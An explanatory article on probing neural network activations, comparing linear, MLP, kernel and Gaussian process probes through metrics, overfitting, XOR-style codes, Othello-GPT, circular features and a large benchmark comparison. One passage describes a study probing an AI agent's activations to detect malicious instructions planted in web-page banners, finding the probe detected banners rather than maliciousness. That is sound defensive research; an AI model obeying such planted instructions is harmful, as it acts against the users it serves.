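# Choosing nonlinear probing estimators for neural network representations

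## What a probe measures and why the estimator matters

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds in its internal states. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a recording, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, which later layers take as input. To probe a layer, a researcher collects its activations for many inputs and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone, such as whether an email is spam, how loud a recording is, or which part of speech a word belongs to. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the activations carry information about it.

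Neuroscientists first used the technique in the early 2000s to predict from brain recordings what a person was seeing. Several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016, and Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio called their classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

A probe's score depends on both the network and the probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, wrote it as a function of the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's data. The same activations can therefore give a high score with one probe and a low score with another.

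### From inputs to a score

Let h stand for the activations of one input at the chosen layer, a vector of d numbers. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho, 2026) studies audio networks with d between 128 and 1,024. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, has d = 3,584 at each layer. Let y stand for the label, the property to predict, and n for the number of labelled examples. The probe's only data are the n pairs (h, y). The network is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the probe trains.

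A probe's inputs depend on choices made before it is trained. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9b after layer 20, where earlier work had found that probes did best. The model produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), so they had to reduce each email to a single vector h. They tried the average and the maximum over tokens, the last token, and a weighted sum.

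The researcher then divides the examples into three sets. They fit the probe's parameters on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings that fitting does not determine, such as the size of a neural-network probe, and compute the final score on the test set. Martel and colleagues used 80%, 10% and 10% of the examples for these sets. They kept all excerpts from one song in the same set, since a probe trained on part of a song may recognise the rest of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not use a validation set, because someone with three known cases of misbehaviour cannot spare one for tuning. They fixed the settings in advance and repeated the training over 10 random shuffles of the data.

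### Accuracy, AUROC and R-squared

For a yes-or-no property, accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the mix of classes. If 95 of 100 test examples are negative, a probe that always predicts "no" has 95% accuracy.

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, does not have this weakness. It is the share of all pairs of a positive and a negative test example in which the probe scores the positive higher, with ties counting half, and chance is 0.5. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) used 20 positive and about 200 negative test examples, which make about 4,000 pairs, so an AUC of 0.998 means that the probe ordered all but about 8 pairs correctly. Because those pairs came from only 20 browsing sessions, the uncertainty is much larger than it would be with 4,000 independent comparisons.

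AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) illustrates this with hypothetical probes. One gives sensible probabilities and another gives far too extreme ones, but they have the same AUROC because they rank the examples identically.

For a numerical property the usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean)

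A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean of the test labels has an R² of 0. A probe that does worse than that constant scores below 0. Many papers also report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the true values, regardless of the predictions' scale.

The choice of metric can change which probe ranks higher. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared a linear probe with seven small neural networks on the same inputs from Qwen3-4B, a language model. The best network had a lower average error than the linear probe (0.117 against 0.124), but the linear probe had a higher correlation than any of the networks (0.834 against at most 0.814).

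### Overfitting, regularisation and the definition of an estimator

A probe overfits when it fits chance patterns in the training examples that do not recur in new ones. Li and colleagues gave their linear probe activations from six layers, each summarised in five ways, which came to 107,520 numbers per example, and they had only a few hundred training examples. A linear probe with that many weights can fit its training set perfectly even when the labels are randomly shuffled, and its test AUC will then be around 0.5. This is possible because, once the number of activations per example, d, is at least n − 1, where n is the number of training examples, any labelling of those examples can be reproduced by some weighted sum of the activations, barring degenerate cases such as duplicate examples.

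Regularisation discourages such fits. The most common form, the L2 penalty, discourages large weights by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the training loss. It also solves a numerical problem that *RAPTOR* (2026) describes for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. If the probe separates the training classes perfectly, doubling all its weights always lowers the training loss, so no finite best solution exists. With any positive λ, one does.

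An estimator is a family of functions together with the rule for fitting it, including the penalty, optimiser and tuning. Two probes from the same family can therefore be different estimators. Suppose a representation has d = 2 activations, measured on n = 100 training examples. The activations are uncorrelated and centred on zero, with typical sizes of 1 and 0.1, and the property is exactly y = h₁ + h₂. Least squares with an L2 penalty gives each activation the weight S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of that activation's squares over the training set, which is 100 for h₁ and 1 for h₂.

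| Penalty λ | Weight on h₁ | Weight on h₂ | Prediction for h = (−0.05, 0.1), true y = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.036 |

Both probes are weighted sums trained on the same data, but they predict opposite signs for y. The heavy penalty has nearly removed the low-variance activation from the sum.

The effect of the penalty can be much smaller in practice. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) refitted linear probes on TabPFNv2, a network for tabular data, and found that raising or lowering the penalty tenfold changed mean accuracy by at most 0.012 at any layer.

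Fitting rules can differ in more than their penalty. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compares two linear probes: logistic regression and the difference between the average activations of the two classes. If a second feature lies at an oblique angle to the one of interest, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference, so the two probes return different directions.

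Four families of estimator cover most probing work:

- A linear probe scores an input by a weighted sum of its activations plus a constant, w·h + b.
- An MLP probe is a small neural network, usually with one hidden layer, that can combine activations in nonlinear ways.
- A kernel probe predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new activations and those of the training examples, with a function k(h, h') to score the similarity.
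- A Gaussian process probe starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the examples, which let Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, separate doubt due to fuzzy labels from doubt due to too few examples.

### Three claims that rest on a probe's score

Researchers cite probe scores as evidence for three claims of increasing strength: that the activations contain information about a property, that this information is easy to read out, and that the network uses it.

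Any probe that reliably beats chance on test data supports the claim that the representation contains information about the label. This claim is modest, since a strong enough probe measures only what the input already holds. A low score does not refute the claim, because the probe may be too weak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists inferring absence from a low score among the misuses of probing. The information a probe finds may also differ from what the label suggests. Li and colleagues used a probe to look for malicious instructions in the web pages that an AI agent visits, and it scored 0.998 when the instructions appeared as banners on screenshots. When they replaced the text with gibberish of the same length, the probe could not reliably rank the malicious banners above the gibberish ones. The activations contained the information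 that a banner was there, but the high score did not show that they contained information about whether its text was malicious.

Ease of readout is defined only relative to an estimator and a number of examples. Belinkov noted that authors wrote of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms. Another team can check a precise claim such as "a linear probe with this penalty reaches an AUROC of 0.9 from 200 examples".

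Probe scores alone cannot establish that a network uses the information a probe recovers. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the network's output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer networks to close nested brackets. Probes could recover each position's nesting depth, but removing the direction they had found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the network's attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967. Further interventions suggested that the nesting information helps direct that attention, so calling it unused would be too strong.

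Larger models also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Of the 200 features most aligned with the probe, only 22 were among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were in both groups flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes could decode a conversation partner's expertise from early layers of a language model, but changing that information affected the output only past the network's midpoint.

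*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in vision networks that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the networks' answers, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

### Which goal needs which probe

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that the research goal should determine the design of the probe. They considered its expressivity, meaning the range of functions it can fit, and its direction, meaning whether it predicts the property from the activations (a decoder) or the activations from the property (an encoder).

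| Goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the property is predictable at all | Decoder | No limit |
| Compare two sets of properties as accounts of the activations | Encoder | No limit in principle, but the richer set has an unfair advantage |
| Choose targets for an intervention | Either | No theoretical limit |
| Find out whether later layers could easily use the property | Decoder | Similar to what later layers compute |
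| Discover how the network arranges the information | Either | As simple as possible, since the form of the function is the hypothesis |

Claims about containment correspond to the top row, and claims about ease of readout correspond to the fourth. Many researchers use a linear probe to measure ease of readout, reasoning that a later layer can take a weighted sum of its inputs. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that most layer-to-layer computation in language models is nonlinear, so restricting probes to linear ones needs its own justification.

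### When two probes disagree

When a linear probe fails on some activations and a nonlinear probe succeeds, the cause may be the network, the estimators or the amount of data, and the scores alone are not enough to identify which. Martel and colleagues ran linear, MLP and kernel probes on the same activations in their audio study and found examples suggesting each cause.

Loudness is a clear case where the network limits what a probe can find. Wav2Vec2, a speech model, rescales every recording to the same volume before processing it, so no estimator could have found the original loudness. The linear and MLP probes both had an R² of 0.00, and the kernel probe had −0.50. The gap between the kernel probe and the others reflects only how much noise each one fitted.

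Martel and colleagues' linear probes for spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a sound is, probably scored badly because of how they were fitted. The linear probe's R² fell below −1 on three of five datasets, while the kernel probe reached at least 0.60 on all five. They concluded that the property lies on a curved surface that a linear probe cannot fit. But the linear family includes the constant prediction, which scores about 0, and with tens of thousands of training examples for 513 parameters, a well-fitted linear probe should not do much worse. Their optimiser changes each parameter by roughly 0.001 per step, so on the smallest dataset, with at most about 10,600 steps, the constant term could move by only about 11, while the targets run to thousands of hertz. When they expressed the same quantity in semitones, which gives much smaller numbers, the linear R² on that dataset rose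 to 0.36. The kernel probe scored 0.70 there, so some real nonlinear gain probably remains.

The effect of training data is harder to isolate. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that adding many negative examples to the training set raised the AUC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average when they had 1 to 10 spam emails, but did not raise it when they had 50 to 150, so a comparison at one sample size may not hold at another. Martel and colleagues trained linear probes for loudness on growing subsets of their largest dataset, and R² rose from below −1 at 4,200 examples to 0.89 at 210,000. They capped training at 100 passes through the data, which allowed about 1,700 optimiser steps on the smallest subset and up to 82,000 on the 210,000 examples. Their learning curve therefore mixes the effect of more examples with that of longer training.

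## Linear probes and the encodings they miss

A linear probe has d + 1 parameters, the weights w and the constant b, which comes to 3,585 for one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its score changes at a constant rate along any direction, and the contribution of one activation never depends on the value of another. For a yes-or-no property, the probe's answer switches at a flat boundary, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3.

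### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training examples, y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the last term is the L2 penalty. The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the true label. No formula gives the best weights, but the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global one and any optimiser that runs for long enough reaches the same solution.

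Ridge regression, the usual choice for numerical properties, minimises squared errors plus the same penalty, and it has an exact solution. Let H be the n × d matrix of training activations and y the list of n labels, both with their training means subtracted. Then

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, and the constant b is the mean label minus w times the mean activations. The matrix HᵀH records how the activations vary together, and inverting it corrects for their correlations. The best λ depends on n, above all when n is below d.

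The difference-of-means probe, w = μ₁ − μ₀, subtracts the average activation of the "no" examples from that of the "yes" examples, so it needs no optimiser or penalty. The decision boundary usually lies halfway between the two means. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, chose this probe because it makes few assumptions. They fitted it to 1,600 sentences at a time and found that it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of the 25 language models they studied.

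The two formulas are closely related because Hᵀy is a multiple of μ₁ − μ₀ when the labels are 0 and 1. A very heavy penalty makes HᵀH negligible next to λI, so ridge regression returns the difference-of-means direction. With a light penalty, it also corrects for features that vary within each class. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights of trained probes as approximating differences of class means. This holds under a heavy penalty, or when the activations within each class spread equally in all directions, but not in general.

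Linear probes are enough for many properties. Tehenan and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to predict the spatial relation. Linear probes were nearly perfect, and small neural network probes did about equally well.

### Two signs and their product

The simplest property that a linear probe cannot read involves two activations, a and b, that each take the value +1 or −1. The label is "yes" when a equals b. Programmers call the opposite label, "a differs from b", XOR (exclusive or), and it is equally hard. With c for the constant, the four possible inputs receive these scores:

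| a | b | Does a equal b? | Linear score | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | c + w₁ + w₂ | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | c − w₁ − w₂ | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | c + w₁ − w₂ | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | c − w₁ + w₂ | −1 |

The scores of the two "yes" inputs add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two "no" inputs. A probe that separated the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs would need positive scores for the first pair and negative scores for the second, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible for any choice of weights.

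If the four inputs are equally common, all three fitting rules return zero weights. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. Ridge regression gives zero weights for any penalty, and logistic regression assigns every input a probability of 0.5.

Other weights do not improve the AUROC. The two "yes" scores are equally far above and below c, as are the two "no" scores, so any linear probe ranks exactly half of the yes-no pairs correctly. Accuracy can still reach 75%, because a line that cuts off the corner (+1, +1) labels three of the four inputs correctly.

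The product ab separates the two answers, since it is +1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no". If the network already computes this product in a third activation, a linear probe that puts all its weight on that activation classifies every point correctly. Otherwise the researcher has to add the product as an input or use a probe that can construct it, as an RBF kernel can on these four points.

### Distances and circles

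The XOR argument works because each input has the same label as its mirror image through the centre, while a linear score that is high at one is equally low at the other. Linear probes fail for the same reason when a network codes a property by distance from a centre. Suppose two activations scatter evenly in all directions around (0, 0), and the property is present when h₁² + h₂² is below some r², so that points with the property form a disc surrounded by points without it. The two classes have the same average, and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A weighted sum of the squares h₁² and h₂² separates them perfectly.

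A linear probe can recover some features of a position on a circle but not others. Suppose two activations, cos θ and sin θ, encode the time of year as an angle θ. The probe can recover either coordinate exactly. It can also pick out any single arc, such as the three months around midsummer, because a straight line can cut one arc off a circle. But no line can separate two opposite arcs, such as the months around both solstices, from the rest. That label depends on cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ, which is quadratic in the activations.

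The choice of numerical target also affects a linear probe's R². If θ runs from −180° to 180° and all angles are equally common, the best linear prediction of θ itself is proportional to sin θ, and its R² is 6/π², or about 0.61. A researcher could mistake this result for a noisy or partly nonlinear code. Training on cos θ and sin θ as separate targets would give an R² of 1 from the same activations.

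### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute over a nonlinear code also depended on the choice of target. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with eight layers and d = 512, on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and the model learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

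The team then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of 20 to 23% on the trained network, depending on the layer, which was only slightly better than the 27 to 29% they had on a copy of the network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network but only to 25 to 26% on the random copy.

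The random copy was an important control. The moves fully determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself from any activations that preserve the moves. The small network failed on the random copy, so it probably did not do this on the trained one.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used this information by adjusting its activations with gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one tile differently. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. They concluded that the network used its representation of the board and that this representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

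Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each tile as mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black, white or empty.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
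| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The nonlinear probe was more accurate because predicting disc colour is an XOR problem. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ, so its colour is the product mt. Othello-GPT encodes m along a direction, and the relationship between that direction and colour reverses with every move, so it nearly cancels out when averaged over a game. The nonlinear probe could multiply m and t, but the new labels mark m directly, which made the multiplication unnecessary.

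This also explains why linear probes for colour did not fail completely. Whether a tile is empty does not depend on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can read it. About 53% of tiles in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a stricter baseline of 0.80, the accuracy of a predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores all flips. The linear probe for colour falls below that. For the "mine or yours" labels, the same kind of baseline reaches 0.81 and the linear probe 0.99, so that probe also captures the effect of the flips.

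Nanda and colleagues also used their linear directions to change the network's moves. They flipped a tile's owner by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. This worked as well as the gradient-based edits and is much simpler. The result is good evidence that the network uses "mine or yours", since a direction that merely correlated with the board would be unlikely to produce the right legal moves.

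The two studies are consistent. Colour is a nonlinear function of these activations, but the board is still linearly encoded. The apparent nonlinearity depended on how people describe the game, not only on the network's geometry. Nanda and colleagues gave an analogy from physics. If a network computing gravity stored the square of a distance, a researcher could call this a nonlinear code for the distance or a linear code for its square.

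A nonlinear probe outperforming a linear one is a reason to look for a second variable that reverses the sign of the first. In Othello, training separate linear probes on black's turns and white's turns would have been a simple way to find the second variable, whose turn it is (t). Because t is constant within each set of examples, the encoding of colour becomes linear.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions of a 99.4% accurate linear probe for the board state from the activations, then trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than random guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy of the board, but a nonlinear copy could remain.

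*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that separate linear probes can miss structure even when they are accurate. Three labels for each of a board's 64 tiles give 192 directions, which linear probes treat as unrelated. The paper's probe learns a vector for each tile and each label, and combines the two by multiplication. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and its tile vectors reflected the layout of the board.

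### Curved features in language models

Findings from Othello-GPT encouraged belief in the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version has plenty of evidence, including directions found for sentiment, truth and refusal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

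Circular features are the standard counterexample. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. Intervention experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

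Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be separate features under this definition, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle cannot, because each constrains the other. Engels and colleagues note that a circular feature is still linear in one sense, since the circle lies in a plane.

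A linear probe can easily identify the day from its position on the circle. A straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the rest, so seven linear scores are enough. Within the plane, the probe fails only on labels that group days from separate parts of the circle, such as "Monday or Thursday". The line from Monday to Thursday crosses the line from Tuesday to Saturday, and a straight boundary between the two pairs would need the crossing point to be on both sides. The probe might still succeed on such labels by using activations outside the plane.

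It is also unclear whether the points between days on the weekday circle mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B around this circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as if there were seven separate states.

Engels and colleagues found that words such as "early" and "late" shift a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3° for clock times, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. By comparison, neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving activations along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. A probe that outputs a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday may therefore be giving a value the model never uses.

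Language models can also represent counts along curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. According to *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), they found that the model tracks the number of characters so far on a curved one-dimensional path, and that attention heads twist this path to compare the count with the line width.

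Curvature like this can make linear probing easier. If a network stored a count c along a straight line, a linear probe could not separate counts between 40 and 50 from all others, because it has only one threshold. If the network stored the pair (c, c²), which traces a parabola, a linear probe could compute 90c − c² − 2000, which is positive only when c is between 40 and 50.

A high linear score does not show that a representation is flat. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs with two underlying quantities, transformed them with random cosine functions and passed them through an untrained neural network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities with an R² close to 1, just as it did from a trained network.

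They then reversed the test and predicted the activations linearly from the two quantities. At a width of 1,024, the R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on its weights. The rest of the untrained network's activations included a great deal of curvature that the linear probe ignored. With so many curved functions of the input available, some weighted sum of them usually approximates the property of interest. This may be why it is hard to find features in large networks that only a nonlinear probe can read.

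### A feature made nonlinear on purpose

In 2026 BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a network with such a feature as a competition, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The network is a small classifier that detects eight properties of short texts, such as whether they mention food or a person's name. One layer, with 64 activations, encodes seven of the properties linearly. Entrants had to find the eighth and explain its geometry.

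The eighth property was whether the text mentions a country. One entrant's linear probe predicted it with an AUROC of 0.487, and a small neural network with 0.987. For the other seven properties, the two probes agreed to within 0.001. The layer stores country mostly along the same direction as food. A text's position on that direction is positive if it mentions food and negative otherwise, while texts that mention a country lie close to zero on either side. The square of the position alone predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976.

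This is a one-dimensional distance code and also a version of the Othello problem. Mentioning a country lowers the position in texts about food and raises it in other texts, so the sign of the signal depends on a second variable. The food and country labels were independent in the data, so the network was not relying on a correlation between them.

Another entrant confirmed that the classifier uses this geometry. Moving texts without a country towards the centre of a two-dimensional version of the code changed the network's answer about country 82% of the time, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it 99% of the time. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases. Linear probes failed at this layer but had an accuracy of about 0.96 at the next, where the network had converted distance back into a direction.

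The puzzle proves that a layer can encode a property that no linear probe detects but the network still uses. It provides little evidence of how often this happens without deliberate design, and one attempt to build a similar code suggests that doing so is hard. An entrant trained a network to store sentiment as a ring in two dimensions of the 64-activation layer, with positive texts on the ring and negative ones at its centre. Distance from the centre predicted sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on the whole layer still scored 0.93, because the other activations encoded some sentiment information linearly.

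## Small neural networks as probes

An MLP probe places a layer of hidden units between the activations and the score. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, then passes the result through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With m hidden units, the score is

score = c + v₁ ReLU(w₁·h + b₁) + … + vₘ ReLU(wₘ·h + bₘ)

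Each wⱼ is a vector of d weights, and vⱼ, bⱼ and c are single numbers. For a yes-or-no property, the logistic function converts the score into a probability, as in a linear probe.

A probe with two hidden ReLU units can tell whether two activations of ±1 have the same sign, which no linear probe can do. The units have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), constants of zero and output weights of 1. Their outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum of the two activations, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. The same pair of units can measure distance from a centre along one direction. BlueDot's puzzle network stored whether a text mentions a country as this kind of distance. Detecting a disc in two dimensions takes more units, and the probe's boundary is a polygon that gets closer to a circle as the number of units grows.

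Two ReLU units can also reproduce any linear probe exactly, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. So if an MLP probe scores clearly lower than a linear probe on test data, the cause is the fitting or the amount of data.

With d = 4,096 and 64 hidden units, the probe has 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 input weights, 64 hidden biases, 64 output weights and one output bias, or 262,273 parameters. A linear probe on the same activations has 4,097, but it can already fit any labelling of a few thousand training examples or fewer, so both probes depend on regularisation to avoid overfitting.

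### Fitting

The loss of an MLP probe is not convex, so training can end at different solutions depending on the initial weights. These weights have to be drawn at random because hidden units that began with the same weights would receive the same updates and stay identical, and the probe would behave as if it had one hidden unit. A number called the seed determines the draw.

An optimiser then repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Most probing papers use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Adam's steps are roughly the same size whatever the scale of the data, so it helps to first rescale activations and numerical targets to a standard deviation of 1.

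Three techniques limit overfitting:

- Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, with much the same effect as an L2 penalty.
- Dropout sets a random share of the hidden units to zero at each step, so the probe cannot depend heavily on any one of them.
- Early stopping holds back some training examples, checks the probe on them after each pass through the rest, and ends training once the result stops improving.

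Early stopping requires holding back some labelled data from training. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of internal signals for checking a language model's reasoning, held back 15% of the training examples. Other papers hold back 10% or 20%. *Auditing the Judge* used a learning rate of 0.001, a penalty of 0.0001 and at most 300 iterations.

A linear probe usually has one setting to tune, the penalty λ. An MLP probe has depth, width, learning rate, weight decay, dropout rate and stopping rule, and a small validation set is not enough to choose reliably among so many combinations.

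### Learning which directions matter

The main advantage of an MLP probe is that training can turn the vectors wⱼ towards the few directions in the activations that matter for the label. The first training step shows how. The starting weights are small, so the probe gives every example a probability near 0.5. Call a unit active on an example if its weighted sum is above zero. The first update to wⱼ is then proportional to

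vⱼ × (sum of h over active "yes" examples − sum of h over active "no" examples)

With balanced classes, this resembles a difference-of-means probe, but it covers only the examples on one side of the unit's boundary, and each unit has a different boundary.

This restriction to one side makes the comparison of two signs learnable. Over all four inputs, the "yes" and "no" classes have the same mean, so a difference-of-means probe gets a difference of zero. Suppose a hidden unit starts with the weights (1, 0.2) and a constant of zero. It is active on (+1, +1), a "yes", and on (+1, −1), a "no", which differ by (0, 2). If vⱼ is positive, the update increases the second weight and turns the unit towards (1, 1). If vⱼ is negative, it turns the unit towards (1, −1). Both directions are useful for the final answer.

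A kernel probe with a fixed kernel cannot adapt its measure of similarity to the labels, because the researcher sets the kernel before fitting. The RBF kernel measures similarity by the distance between two activation vectors, to which every activation contributes. If 4,096 independent activations have equal variance and the label depends on two of them, those two contribute on average 0.05% of the squared distance. An MLP probe can increase its weights on the two relevant activations and shrink the others, but it needs enough examples to identify them.

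### Variation between seeds

A drawback of this flexibility is that two MLP probes with the same settings and data can give different scores. In the example above, both units of a two-unit network might learn to respond to the same input, so the network would never separate the classes. This is one reason to use 64 units for a problem that two could solve, since some of the 64 are likely to start with useful weights.

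*Auditing the Judge* measured a spread of 0.003 to 0.014 in AUROC between random seeds. Even runs with the same seed differed by about 0.002, because the software divided its sums among processor threads differently from run to run. Differences between seeds can be much larger when the test data differ from the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined SAPLMA, a small feed-forward probe for judging whether a language model's statements are true. When the probe was transferred to a different kind of task, the standard deviation of its score across five seeds was 0.10 on one dataset and 0.05 for an average over three datasets.

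An MLP probe's results depend on its random initialization, so a gain of 0.01 over a linear probe from a single seed may be luck. Logistic regression with a penalty reaches the same solution from any start, so a linear probe has almost none of this variation. Training several MLP probes and averaging their predictions reduces the problem, and *Auditing the Judge* used an ensemble of five.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

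In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of estimators on language-model activations while testing whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder features than on the original activations. They needed strong conventional probes for a fair test, so they tuned five methods on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences, spam, and texts containing the phrase "living room".

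They took the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, after layer 20, where the conventional probes did best. In the standard condition they trained on 1,024 examples, or on as many as the dataset had. The test sets had at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average. Each method had ten settings to choose from:

| Method | How it predicts | Range of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of activations, with an L2 penalty | Penalties from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ |
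| PCA regression | Logistic regression on the directions with the most variance, without a penalty | 1 to 100 directions |
| Nearest neighbours | Labels of the most similar training examples | Up to 100 neighbours |
| XGBoost | Sum of many small decision trees | 50 to 250 trees, 2 to 5 levels deep, and six other settings |
| MLP | ReLU network trained with Adam | 1 to 3 hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, five learning rates, five weight decays |

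The way they chose among the ten settings depended on the number of training examples:

| Training examples (n) | How they compared settings |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | AUROC on the training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Repeatedly train on all but two examples and test on those two |
| 13 to 128 | Split into six parts and hold out each part in turn |
| More than 128 | Train on 80%, validate on 20% |

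With 1,024 examples, this left about 819 for training and 205 for validation. They then chose among the methods in the same way, taking the one with the highest validation AUROC and reporting its test AUROC, a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows". Someone without the test labels could make the same choice, whereas choosing the method with the best test score would favor whichever method had the most attempts.

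Logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC of the five methods. This supports using a linear probe as the default for such tasks, but it does not show that MLP probes are of little use.

Many of the tasks left little room for improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues list individual scores for 46 of their datasets, and logistic regression had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on 21 of them. The ranking of methods on such datasets can depend on the third decimal place, and counting wins gives these near-ties as much weight as large differences.

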